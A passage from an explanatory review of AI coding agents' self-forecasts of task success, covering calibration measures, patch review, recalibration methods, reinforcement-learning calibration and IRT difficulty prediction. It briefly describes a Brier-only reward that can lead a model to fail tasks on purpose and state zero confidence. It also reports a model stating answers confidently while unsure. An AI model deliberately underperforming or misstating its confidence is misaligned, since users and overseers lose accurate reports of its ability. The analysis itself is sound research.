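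*Blind Spots* reports no AUROC, but its Brier scores allow a rough check of how well a model's estimates separate successes from failures. Subtracting a model's average overconfidence $d$ from all of its estimates lowers its Brier score by $d^2$. For GLM-5.2, this gives $0.21 - 0.13^2 \approx 0.19$, compared with 0.20 for predicting the base rate on every task. For Tmax-9B, both scores are about 0.25, and for Qwen3.5-9B, the adjusted score is 0.26 and the base-rate score is 0.24. So even without the average error, the estimates would score about as well as a single constant. They could still help rank tasks, since a model can put tasks in roughly the right order while spreading its estimates too widely. But the scores suggest that differences between a model's estimates overstate the differences in its chance of success.

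### Comparing the forecast with a review of the finished patch

If the forecast is this weak, an obvious alternative is to let the agent do the task and then ask whether the result is right. The reviewer has strictly more information, because it can read the patch as well as the issue and the code. Kaddour and colleagues tried this with the same three models on the same tasks, and the reviews ranked the tasks slightly worse than the forecasts had (95% intervals in parentheses):

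| Model | AUROC before the run | AUROC after the run | Mean estimate before | Mean estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 70% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 64% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 99% | 77% |

None of the three differences is statistically significant. If the two methods were equally good, all three comparisons would favour the forecast by chance about one time in eight, or more often if the same odd tasks affect all three models. The preprint says that forecasts "tend" to discriminate better. The abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, omits "tend", and 100 tasks are too few to support that stronger claim. The safer conclusion is that seeing the patch brought no clear benefit. Calibration results were mixed. The review was less well calibrated than the forecast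 for GPT-5.2-Codex, slightly better for Claude and much better for Gemini.

Kaddour and colleagues suspect that more information fails to help because a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer and draws its attention away from the difficulty of the task. The qutebrowser task fits this account. Before the run, the predictor gave a 45% chance of success because of the unknown Chromium setting. After the run, the reviewer saw a tidy patch with sound-looking logic and gave 82%, but the patch failed. One example can't establish the mechanism, but another result gives it a little more support. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs raised Claude's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, level with its pre-run forecast, but did not improve GPT-5.2-Codex's.

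Other results also show that reviewing finished work is hard for models. In a larger experiment on SWE-bench Verified by Barkan and colleagues, only four of ten models ranked tasks significantly better after finishing them than after their first step. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests newer models as reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong work and rejected 8% of the correct work, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong work and rejected 58% of the correct work. For yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC is the average of the share of correct work accepted and the share of wrong work rejected, which is 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for Astra. The tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Pro, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign here that review has become easy for stronger models.

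For someone deciding whether to pay for a run, this makes the forecast look better than its AUROC alone would. A review comes only after the user has paid for the run, and it adds its own cost, which was $0.23 per task in the SWE-bench Pro experiment.

### Does the model predict itself, or only the task?

A model could rank tasks fairly well just by recognising which ones are hard for everybody. In question answering, Kadavath and colleagues found that most of what their models learned was about this general difficulty, and only a small part was specific to each model. The evidence for agents is more anecdotal.

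*Blind Spots* gives two examples from Terminal-Bench 2.1. In one task, which involves setting up token authentication for a websocket network connection, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 runs (81%), close to its estimate, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. Qwen3.5-9B's real success probability is therefore very likely below 10%, and an unlucky run can't explain its overestimate, whereas it could in the single runs of Kaddour and colleagues. Both models seem to have based their estimates on the same outward features of the task, which were irrelevant to whether Qwen3.5-9B could solve it. On another task, which involves the machine-learning tool MLflow, the estimates did fit each model's ability. Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and solved it in 1 of 32 runs, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and solved it in 29 of 32.

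If models mostly judge the task, asking several of them won't give independent opinions. On SWE-bench Pro, the three models' forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87 of the 100 tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. This is less bad than it sounds, partly because Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly every task close to a 100% chance, so when all three agreed, they almost always predicted success. The 13% is also lower than any of the three agents' success rates, presumably because a shared prediction of success counted as correct only if all three agents succeeded. Even so, a user who took agreement between three leading models as confirmation would have been misled on about 76 of the 100 tasks.

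### Models of late 2026

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra is the most recent model that gave success estimates in these experiments, and it was still far too confident on problems at the edge of its ability. This result doesn't show how well newer models estimate their chances on ordinary programming tasks, where they now fail much less often.

Developers test their models before anyone else can, but they don't seem to routinely measure how well a model predicts its own success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on invented facts and honesty under pressure, among many others, but none on forecasting success at a task. The closest is a test of factual questions that the model may decline to answer. Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. In July 2026, Anthropic also reported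 a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently although it was unsure. That finding is about answers, but if something similar happens with forecasts, a model's stated chance of success leaves out information that the model has.

More recent work tests how well agents forecast other things about their own runs. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long a task would take them. The main experiments used Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the forecasts were mostly too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long they will take (the planning fallacy). *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) had coding agents predict how many tokens they would use. Their predictions were systematically too low and only modestly correlated with actual use. Agents therefore tend to be too pessimistic about time and too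 optimistic about tokens, so a user who wants to correct a success estimate can't assume that the same correction will work for cost.

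## Why are the estimates too high, and can they be corrected?

Researchers have proposed several causes for the high estimates, but they have tested them mostly on question answering and hardly at all on forecasts of agent runs. Correcting the estimates doesn't require knowing the cause. Given a record of past runs, a simple formula can bring the average down to the right level, although it can't improve the ranking of the tasks.

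### Hard tasks and easy tasks

People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues looked for it in 11 language models. Over six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. On two sets where they did well, science questions and reading comprehension, all but one of the models were underconfident.

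Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the team also built a test called LifeEval that varies only difficulty. Each prompt gives a model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%, so confidence rose by only 46 points while the real probability rose by 82.

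The usual explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. If a model's confidence tracks difficulty only roughly, its estimates stay too close to the middle, which makes them too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. This doesn't explain why the models were also overconfident on average. Michael and colleagues suggest that models can't adjust for gaps in their knowledge that they haven't detected. In the five reasoning models, overconfidence grew by only about 2 points when difficulty rose by 10 points, compared with 7 for the other models.

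The agent results fit this explanation only partly. The best test is Suvarna and colleagues' comparison of easier and harder tasks. Tmax-9B's success rate was 24 points lower on the harder tasks. If its estimates had responded to difficulty as weakly as the average model's did in LifeEval, its overconfidence would have grown by about 10 points, but it grew by only 2 or 3. Barkan and colleagues also cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which the calibration of models' forecasts on multiple-choice questions depended less on difficulty than people's does. The hard-easy effect is well established for models' confidence in their answers, but it probably isn't the main reason agents' forecasts are too high.

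### Requirements that the description leaves out

Unstated requirements in the hidden tests could also make forecasts too high, because the forecaster can't see them. To resolve one Django issue, an agent must stop a date-selection widget from crashing when a user submits an enormous year. The test requires the widget to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which appears nowhere in the issue.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how many benchmark tasks have tests that could reject a correct fix. They had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models judged that a reasonable, correct fix could fail. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the bad tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. The top 30 submissions to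 SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

Flagged tasks could also be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests and then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. But weaker tests let more patches through even when the original tests were fair. When the researchers made the same model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the newly passing patches they inspected missed a related case that the original test had rightly covered. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would raise a submission's score by up to 12 points, which is an upper limit on the effect.

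Broken tasks don't fully explain the high forecasts on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If GPT-5.2-Codex failed all of these but would have solved working versions as often as the other tasks, fixing them would raise its success rate from 35% to 50%, still 20 points below its mean estimate. Under the same assumptions, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate would rise from 22% to 31%, compared with a mean estimate of 99%. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates were also about 50 points too high on the open conjectures it worked on, which had no hidden tests.

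Hidden requirements explain the overconfidence only if models don't allow for them. If a third of tasks have one and a forecaster can't identify which, it should lower all its estimates. Nobody in these studies checked this by telling the forecaster about the problem or by comparing its forecasts with results from the loosened tests. Ge and colleagues improved the ranking of tasks by adding tests, solutions and project code (the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.77 on GSO, a benchmark about making programs faster), but this gain doesn't concern the average level of the estimates. They also note that their experiments can't show whether these materials cause the difficulty or only reveal it.

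### Reluctance to state doubt

Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate of 99% is hard to explain as a misjudgement of the tasks' difficulty. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the model avoids expressing uncertainty, but they did not test this.

Such reluctance may come partly from the training that makes models more helpful. Developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research finding that reward models often favour confident responses, whether or not they are correct. This would teach a language model to sound confident. Michael and colleagues also mention this idea, but only as a possibility.

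There is better evidence that something inside models inflates the confidence they state. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions of two small models, with about 3 billion parameters each, and then asked how confident they were in their answers. When a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one and compared the model's internal activations in the two cases. They found a small set of components linked to the overconfidence, largely the same across different sets of questions. Adjusting the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence reduced the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other.

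This is a causal test because the researchers changed the components and the stated confidence changed. But it covers small models judging answers they have already given, and it doesn't show that training on human preferences created the components. A lower calibration error also doesn't show that the new estimates were more informative, since lowering every estimate could have a similar effect.

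Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models favour their own work by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review each other's patches and their own on 25 tasks. Both models gave higher estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex's patches, by 23 points when GPT-5.2-Codex was reviewing and by 19 points when Gemini 3 Pro was. Both were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism can't be the main cause. It also doesn't apply to estimates made before a run, because there is no patch yet.

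### Recalibration: Platt scaling and isotonic regression

A user who knows that an agent's estimates are usually too high can adjust them. Platt scaling does this with a straight line in log-odds. If $p$ is the stated probability and $p'$ the corrected one,

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The number $a$ moves all the estimates up or down, and $b$ stretches or shrinks the differences between them. The user chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimize log loss on past runs.

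Suppose an agent has attempted 200 tasks. It gave half of them a 0.9 chance of success and solved 50% of those, and it gave the other half a 0.6 chance and solved 30%. Its mean estimate was 0.75 and its success rate was 0.40, so it was overconfident by 35 percentage points. In log-odds, the estimates are 2.20 and 0.41, and the corresponding success rates are 0 and −0.85. The line through these two points has slope $b = 0.85/1.79 \approx 0.47$ and intercept $a \approx -1.04$. If the agent gives a new task a 0.8 chance (1.39 in log-odds), the corrected log-odds are $-1.04 + 0.47 \times 1.39 \approx -0.38$, which is a probability of about 0.41.

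| | Stated estimates | After Platt scaling | Base rate for every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Overconfidence | 35 points | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.355 | 0.230 | 0.240 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Most of the improvement in the Brier score comes from getting the average right, which the base rate does just as well. The estimates' own contribution is the small step from 0.240 to 0.230. The AUROC stays at 0.60 because Platt scaling with a positive $b$ never changes the order of the estimates. (A negative $b$ would reverse it, which would mean that the agent did better on the tasks it rated lower.)

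Isotonic regression does not assume a straight line. It finds the rising set of steps that best fits past outcomes. Suppose the 200 tasks had instead come in four groups of 50, with estimates of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and success rates of 30%, 46%, 34% and 50%. The success rate falls between the two middle groups even though the estimate rises, so the method merges them and gives both their joint rate of 40%. The corrected estimates are then 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Isotonic regression can fit more complicated errors than a straight line can, but it needs more data. Merging also creates ties between tasks that originally had different estimates, which can change the AUROC slightly.

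About a hundred past outcomes can be enough for Platt scaling. *Pinocchio* (2026) presents a model that estimates whether other language models' responses are correct. Platt scaling on about 100 labelled examples cut the model's calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.080. The model ranked responses less well on subjects missing from its training data, and recalibration corrected the overall level of its estimates but not the ranking. A hundred outcomes cost more to collect for agents. Ge and colleagues cite $350 to $500 for one pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so a hundred runs would cost about $70 to $100.

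Recalibration helps when the user bases the confidence cut-off on something like the cost of a run, but not when they pick the cut-off that worked best on past data. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) tested recalibration on an agent's confidence in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, where the decision was when to intervene. Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions were exactly as good as before. The researchers had picked the best cut-off from past data both times, and each cut-off on the old scale has a matching one on the new scale that separates the same cases.

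A correction also goes out of date when the model changes. One fitted to GPT-5.2-Codex's results on SWE-bench Pro would lower typical estimates to about 35%, which would be far too low for Claude Opus 5. Changing only the scaffold can also make a correction inaccurate. One fitted to Qwen3.5-9B's results under its better scaffold would leave the model's estimates 18 points too high under OpenHands. Changing the tasks is sometimes less harmful. Subtracting the same number of points from Tmax-9B's estimates would have worked on both the easier and the harder tasks.

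One formula also assumes that the errors are alike for all kinds of task. If an agent overrates itself on database bugs but not on documentation, a single correction will be too weak for the first and too strong for the second. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) therefore groups similar code-revision tasks and fits a separate Platt correction to each group. This can also improve the overall ranking by moving all the database bugs below the documentation tasks. However, each group needs its own past outcomes to fit the correction.

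### Does a more critical prompt add information?

Asking a model to be more critical lowers its estimates. Because the estimates were too high, lowering them can reduce calibration error even if the model gets no better at predicting which tasks will fail, so that reduction alone doesn't show that the prompt works.

Kaddour and colleagues checked whether their bug-hunting prompt finds real problems by comparing its estimates with those from ordinary reviews of the same patches. If it does, estimates should fall further for failed patches than for successful ones, but they should fall equally if the prompt simply lowers estimates regardless of patch quality.

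| Model | Fall for successful patches | Fall for failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt only lowered the estimates. It reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews reduced it to 0.01. The 0.01 is less impressive than it looks, because stating the base rate every time would give zero. The bug hunt cost $0.52 per task, more than twice as much as an ordinary review, and with this model it provided no benefit that Platt scaling couldn't. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell more on failed patches, which suggests that the bug hunt did find some bugs, but with 100 tasks neither difference is statistically significant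 ($p = 0.09$ and $p = 0.18$).

This prompt needs a finished patch, so it can't be used before a run. A pre-run version could ask the model to list reasons it might fail. Asking people why they might be wrong makes them less overconfident, and Michael and colleagues suggest trying something similar with models. A test of this should compare how much the estimates fall on tasks the agent later solves with how much they fall on tasks it later fails.

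### Training a model to give calibrated estimates

Because a correction can't improve the ranking, some researchers train the model itself to make better estimates. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can be based on the Brier score. If the model states a confidence $c$ and the outcome $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it receives

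$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

Because the Brier score is proper, a model's expected reward is highest when it outputs its true success probability $q$, and that maximum is $1 - q(1-q)$.

Used alone, this reward can favor deliberate failure. A model with an even chance of success can expect 0.75 if it tries and honestly states 50%, but it gets 1 if it fails on purpose and states 0%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that this can happen on practical datasets, and that adding a reward for being correct prevents it. With one extra point for success, a model that has probability $q$ of succeeding, tries, and states $q$ can expect $q + 1 - q(1-q) = 1 + q^2$. For any $q > 0$, this is more than the 1 it would get by failing deliberately.

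Estimates are also hard to correct because models tend to give the same few numbers. If a model nearly always gives 90% or 95%, training rarely has a low estimate to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first training the model on examples with a wide range of confidence levels, taken from its own success rates. This improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

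In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) applied this kind of training to an agent. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old open model, on ALFWorld. At every step, the agent wrote an action and then its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. Training ran for 120 rounds, each with six attempts at each of four tasks. The agent earned reward for succeeding and for a good Brier score, which compared every confidence it had stated with the attempt's final outcome. It also earned small bonuses for using the right format and for not bunching its estimates.

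Hathidara tried four versions of the calibration reward and a control that rewarded only success and format. The results below come from 128 new tasks.

| Measure | Before training | Control | Four calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
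| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Within-task AUROC, first step | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.45–0.60 |

Much of the large fall in calibration error comes from the agent learning the base rate, as Hathidara points out. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts are longer. Stating 5.7% every time would give a Brier score of 0.054, no worse than the weakest of the trained versions. One of the bonuses also kept some estimates too high because it rewarded confidence near 50%. Under that bonus, the agent scores best by stating about 18% when the chance of success is 5.7%. Mean confidence in that version ended at 16%.

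The AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned something about individual tasks. The closest thing to a pre-run estimate comes at the first step, which Hathidara calls step 0, when the agent has already written its first action but hasn't yet seen any result. Before training, the agent's estimates at this step barely distinguished between tasks. In a separate check with the randomness turned off, it stated exactly 50% on all 64 tasks. After training, its AUROC at this step was between 0.64 and 0.70.

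The agent had learned which tasks it would probably fail, but its first-step confidence did no better than chance at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, as one would expect so early in an attempt. Hathidara had chosen in advance to use within-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test, and none of the four versions improved it.

Training also added little new knowledge about tasks. The untrained agent could already rank tasks well after seeing its first results, and training let it do much of this at the first step. If a user had let the agent start every task and continued only with the half it was most confident about after three steps, 36% of attempts would have succeeded before training and 35–36% after. The benefit of training is that the agent can give a useful estimate before its first action has had any effect, so the user can avoid starting tasks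 that are likely to fail.

The other results are less clear. On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, first-step confidence became better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, but Hathidara could not tell whether the calibration reward was responsible. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded in only 1–2% of attempts, too few to judge. A model twice the size improved on ALFWorld, but the improvement could be due to chance. Each version of the main experiment was trained only once, so the differences between the four rewards may also be due to chance.

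## Can earlier agents' results predict success on a new task?

Public leaderboards record which tasks many earlier agents passed and failed, information that a model forecasting its own success doesn't have in its prompt. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, turns such a record into success probabilities. Plain IRT works only for tasks that some agents have already tried, but researchers have extended it to new tasks by predicting each task's difficulty from its text. These estimates usually predict success better than the agent's average success rate does, but part of their published accuracy depends on materials that a user doesn't have before a run.

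### Fitting abilities and difficulties

The simplest form of IRT, the Rasch model, gives each agent $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$. The probability that the agent passes the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 0.73, and if it is two units higher, 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. Researchers therefore have to fix the zero point, for instance by setting the average ability to zero.

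The data are a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task. A cell contains 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, or nothing if the agent never tried the task. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded results most probable, which is to say those that maximise

$$\prod_{(i,j)\ \text{tried}} p_{ij}^{\,y_{ij}}\,(1-p_{ij})^{1-y_{ij}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the result in the cell, and the product includes only cells that have a result. At the maximum, each agent's probabilities add up to the number of tasks it passed, and each task's probabilities add up to the number of agents that passed it.

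Suppose an agent tried three tasks with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and passed two. An ability of 0.8 gives it chances of 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2, the number of tasks it passed, so 0.8 is the best estimate. If it had passed all three, no finite ability would make the chances add up to 3. Many researchers avoid this problem by assuming in advance that abilities and difficulties follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

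*CWE-bench* (2026) fits a Rasch model to agents' results on 250 computer-security tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted chance of success is 77% for the strongest tier of agents, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the weakest. On each of 66 tasks, even the strongest agent's fitted chance is below 50%. Every agent tried every task four times, so the agents' fitted abilities are in the same order as their average scores. Such a model adds more when agents have tried different tasks, because an agent that passed half of a hard set gets a higher ability estimate than one that passed half of an easy set.

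Estimates of a task's difficulty are less precise when fewer agents have attempted it, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that benchmarks often have few models relative to their number of questions. With one run per agent, the standard error of a task's difficulty is at least $2/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ agents. For 30 agents that is 0.37, enough to change a predicted success probability of 0.50 to 0.41 or 0.59.

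The plain model gives no information about a task that no agent has tried. The task's column is empty, so its difficulty does not appear in the product and every value fits the data equally well. The best option is to assume average difficulty, but then an agent gets the same estimate for every new task, which is no more useful for choosing between tasks than the agent's base rate.

### Predicting difficulty from a task's text

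Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, filled this gap for question answering by predicting a question's difficulty from its text. They used the results of 172 language models on 22 datasets. A small language model turned each question into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that reflects the question's content. They then trained a formula that predicts difficulty as a weighted sum of these numbers. The predicted difficulties fitted the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated from the answers themselves, including on questions left out of the training.

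Ge and colleagues adapted the method to coding agents in April 2026. They first fitted an ordinary IRT model to public leaderboard results. Then they held the fitted difficulties fixed and used ridge regression to predict them from a list of task features $f_j$:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_j \left(\beta_j - w^\top f_j - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises errors in the predicted difficulty. The second penalises large weights. Without it, the formula could fit the known tasks perfectly by coincidence and fail on new ones, because an embedding can contain thousands of numbers while the benchmark has only a few hundred tasks. The researchers chose $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, by testing different values on tasks they had set aside.

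They tried two kinds of features: an embedding of the task's text and its reference solution, and a list of 15 grades from language models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 12 of the grades, including how much specialised knowledge the task needs (1 to 5), whether the description hints at the solution (0 to 3) and how complex the actual code change is (1 to 5). For the other three, GPT-5.4 explored the project with a command line and graded its size, the complexity of its programming languages and how spread out the fix was likely to be.

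Their other change was to split an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{scaffold}} - \beta_{\text{task}})$$

If a model has an ability of 1.0, its scaffold adds 0.3 and the task's predicted difficulty is 2.0, the sum is 1.0 + 0.3 − 2.0 = −0.7, and the agent has a 0.33 chance of success. With a scaffold of −0.7, the sum would be −1.7 and the chance 0.15. Splitting the ability lets researchers combine leaderboards. Two benchmarks rarely test the same model in the same scaffold, but they often share models, and those shared models put the tasks of both on one scale. On the scale fitted to all four of the benchmarks in the study, the average difficulty was −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO, the benchmark about making programs faster. (That fit left out the tasks no agent had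 solved.)

### Results on new tasks

To test the predictions, Ge and colleagues hid a fifth of each benchmark's tasks, fitted everything to the rest, and predicted every agent's result on the hidden tasks. They repeated this until they had hidden each task once. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions.

| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
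| Agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embedding | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| 15 grades | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Embedding and grades | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Oracle | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

An agent's average rate is the same for every task, so as a predictor it gets all of its AUROC from ranking strong agents above weak ones. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) likewise reports 0.715 on a collection of 17 benchmarks when every task is given the same difficulty. The numbers in the table therefore aren't comparable with the 0.62 and 0.64 that GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 got when forecasting their own runs, because each of those figures covers a single agent. The improvement over the first row comes from the task's features. The combined features close 54% of the gap between the average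 rate and the oracle on SWE-bench Verified, and about 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The oracle is an IRT model fitted to all the results, including those it is scored on, so its AUROC is too high to be a fair benchmark. Another experiment in the same paper gives a fairer comparison. It hid individual results instead of whole tasks, so the model could use other agents' results on the same task. Its AUROC was about 0.94 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.925 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, close to the oracle, but only 0.875 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.814 on GSO. The comparison is rough because the two experiments hid different things. Still, it suggests that on GSO, other agents' results on a task predict success only slightly better than the task's text and reference solution, which reached 0.787, while on Terminal-Bench 2.0 the advantage is much larger.

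Ge and colleagues don't report how well calibrated the probabilities are, and there is reason to expect them to be too extreme, because the formula ignores errors in the predicted difficulty. Suppose an agent's ability is 2 units above a task's predicted difficulty, so the formula gives a 0.88 chance of success. If the predicted difficulty is equally likely to be 2 units too high or 2 units too low, the true chance is either 0.98 or 0.50, which average 0.74. Allowing for such errors therefore moves the estimate towards 0.5. The formula's estimates need recalibrating on past results before anyone compares them with the cost of a run.

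### What a user has before the run

Somebody with a live bug could not reach the 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, because the embedding includes the reference solution and Claude Opus 4.6 saw the solution and the tests while grading. Ge and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with graded features from fewer sources. They extracted the grades again for each set of sources, so that nothing leaked from an excluded source, and then kept the 15 most useful features. In the table below, each column adds one source to those on its left.

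| Benchmark | Problem statement | + project's code | + tests | + reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| GSO | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.774 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.799 |

A user always has the problem statement and normally has the code. On a live issue, the solution doesn't exist yet, and usually neither do the tests that will grade the work. The realistic figures are therefore those for the statement and code together. On SWE-bench Verified, that figure is 0.797, which is 0.079 above the agent's average rate. Using all four sources gives a gain of 0.127. The statement and code also provide most of the four-source gain on SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0.

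On GSO, none of this information improves on the average rate. With the problem statement and the code, the AUROC is 0.713, slightly below the 0.718 for the average rate. This makes sense because an agent passes if its program reaches at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version, and the required speed is unknown to anyone who hasn't seen that version. The Terminal-Bench figures may overstate how well the method works, because the grading prompt for that benchmark in the main experiment included the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard, which a user's task would not have.

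Exploring the code adds between 0.003 and 0.017. GPT-5.4 did this in a short agent run of 8 to 15 commands per task, so for many purposes using the text alone would be better.

A language model can usefully judge how difficult a task is without any record of past results. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, tested several ways to find an agent's failures early. In one, a language model rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 4, and the hardest-rated tasks were run first. On SWE-bench Verified, 53.0% of the 100 tasks chosen this way ended in failure, compared with 27.4% of tasks chosen at random. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 failed 91.7% of the tasks chosen by a language-model judge and 64.5% of random ones. Such ratings can rank tasks, but turning them into probabilities for a given agent requires some of that agent's results.

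### New combinations and new benchmarks

Splitting an agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part also makes it possible to predict how a model will do in a scaffold it has never used, provided that both appear elsewhere in the data. Ge and colleagues tested this by hiding all the results of such pairs. The AUROC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 0.852 and 0.839 for a baseline that used each task's average success rate among the other agents as its prediction. These are the paper's highest figures for any prediction of unseen agents or tasks, but they come from the easiest setting, in which many other agents have already tried every task. The method can therefore help a developer estimate how a new combination will do on an existing benchmark, but it is little help with a new issue that no agent has tried.

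In the hardest test, the researchers fitted the model to three benchmarks and predicted results on a fourth, where it had no earlier results. The 15 grades alone gave the best AUROC, 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO. Predicting each language model's average success rate gave 0.571 and 0.637, and the oracle got 0.913 and 0.912. Adding embeddings to the grades lowered the AUROC to 0.674 and 0.719, perhaps because an embedding reflects a text's subject as much as its difficulty, and subjects differ between benchmarks.

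A company's private code probably resembles an unseen benchmark more than hidden tasks from a familiar one. The grades in this experiment also relied on solutions and tests. A company that applies the published formula to its own issues, with no results of its own to fit it to, should therefore expect less accurate predictions than those reported here.

### Unseen models and the assumption that abilities add up

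The method can't make predictions for a language model with no recorded results, because it has no estimate of that model's ability. Newer models have since replaced the most capable ones in the data, which were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Truong and colleagues partly addressed this problem for question answering by predicting a model's ability from the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. They got an AUROC of 0.82 when both the models and the questions were new. But many developers, especially of proprietary models, don't publish how much computing power they used.

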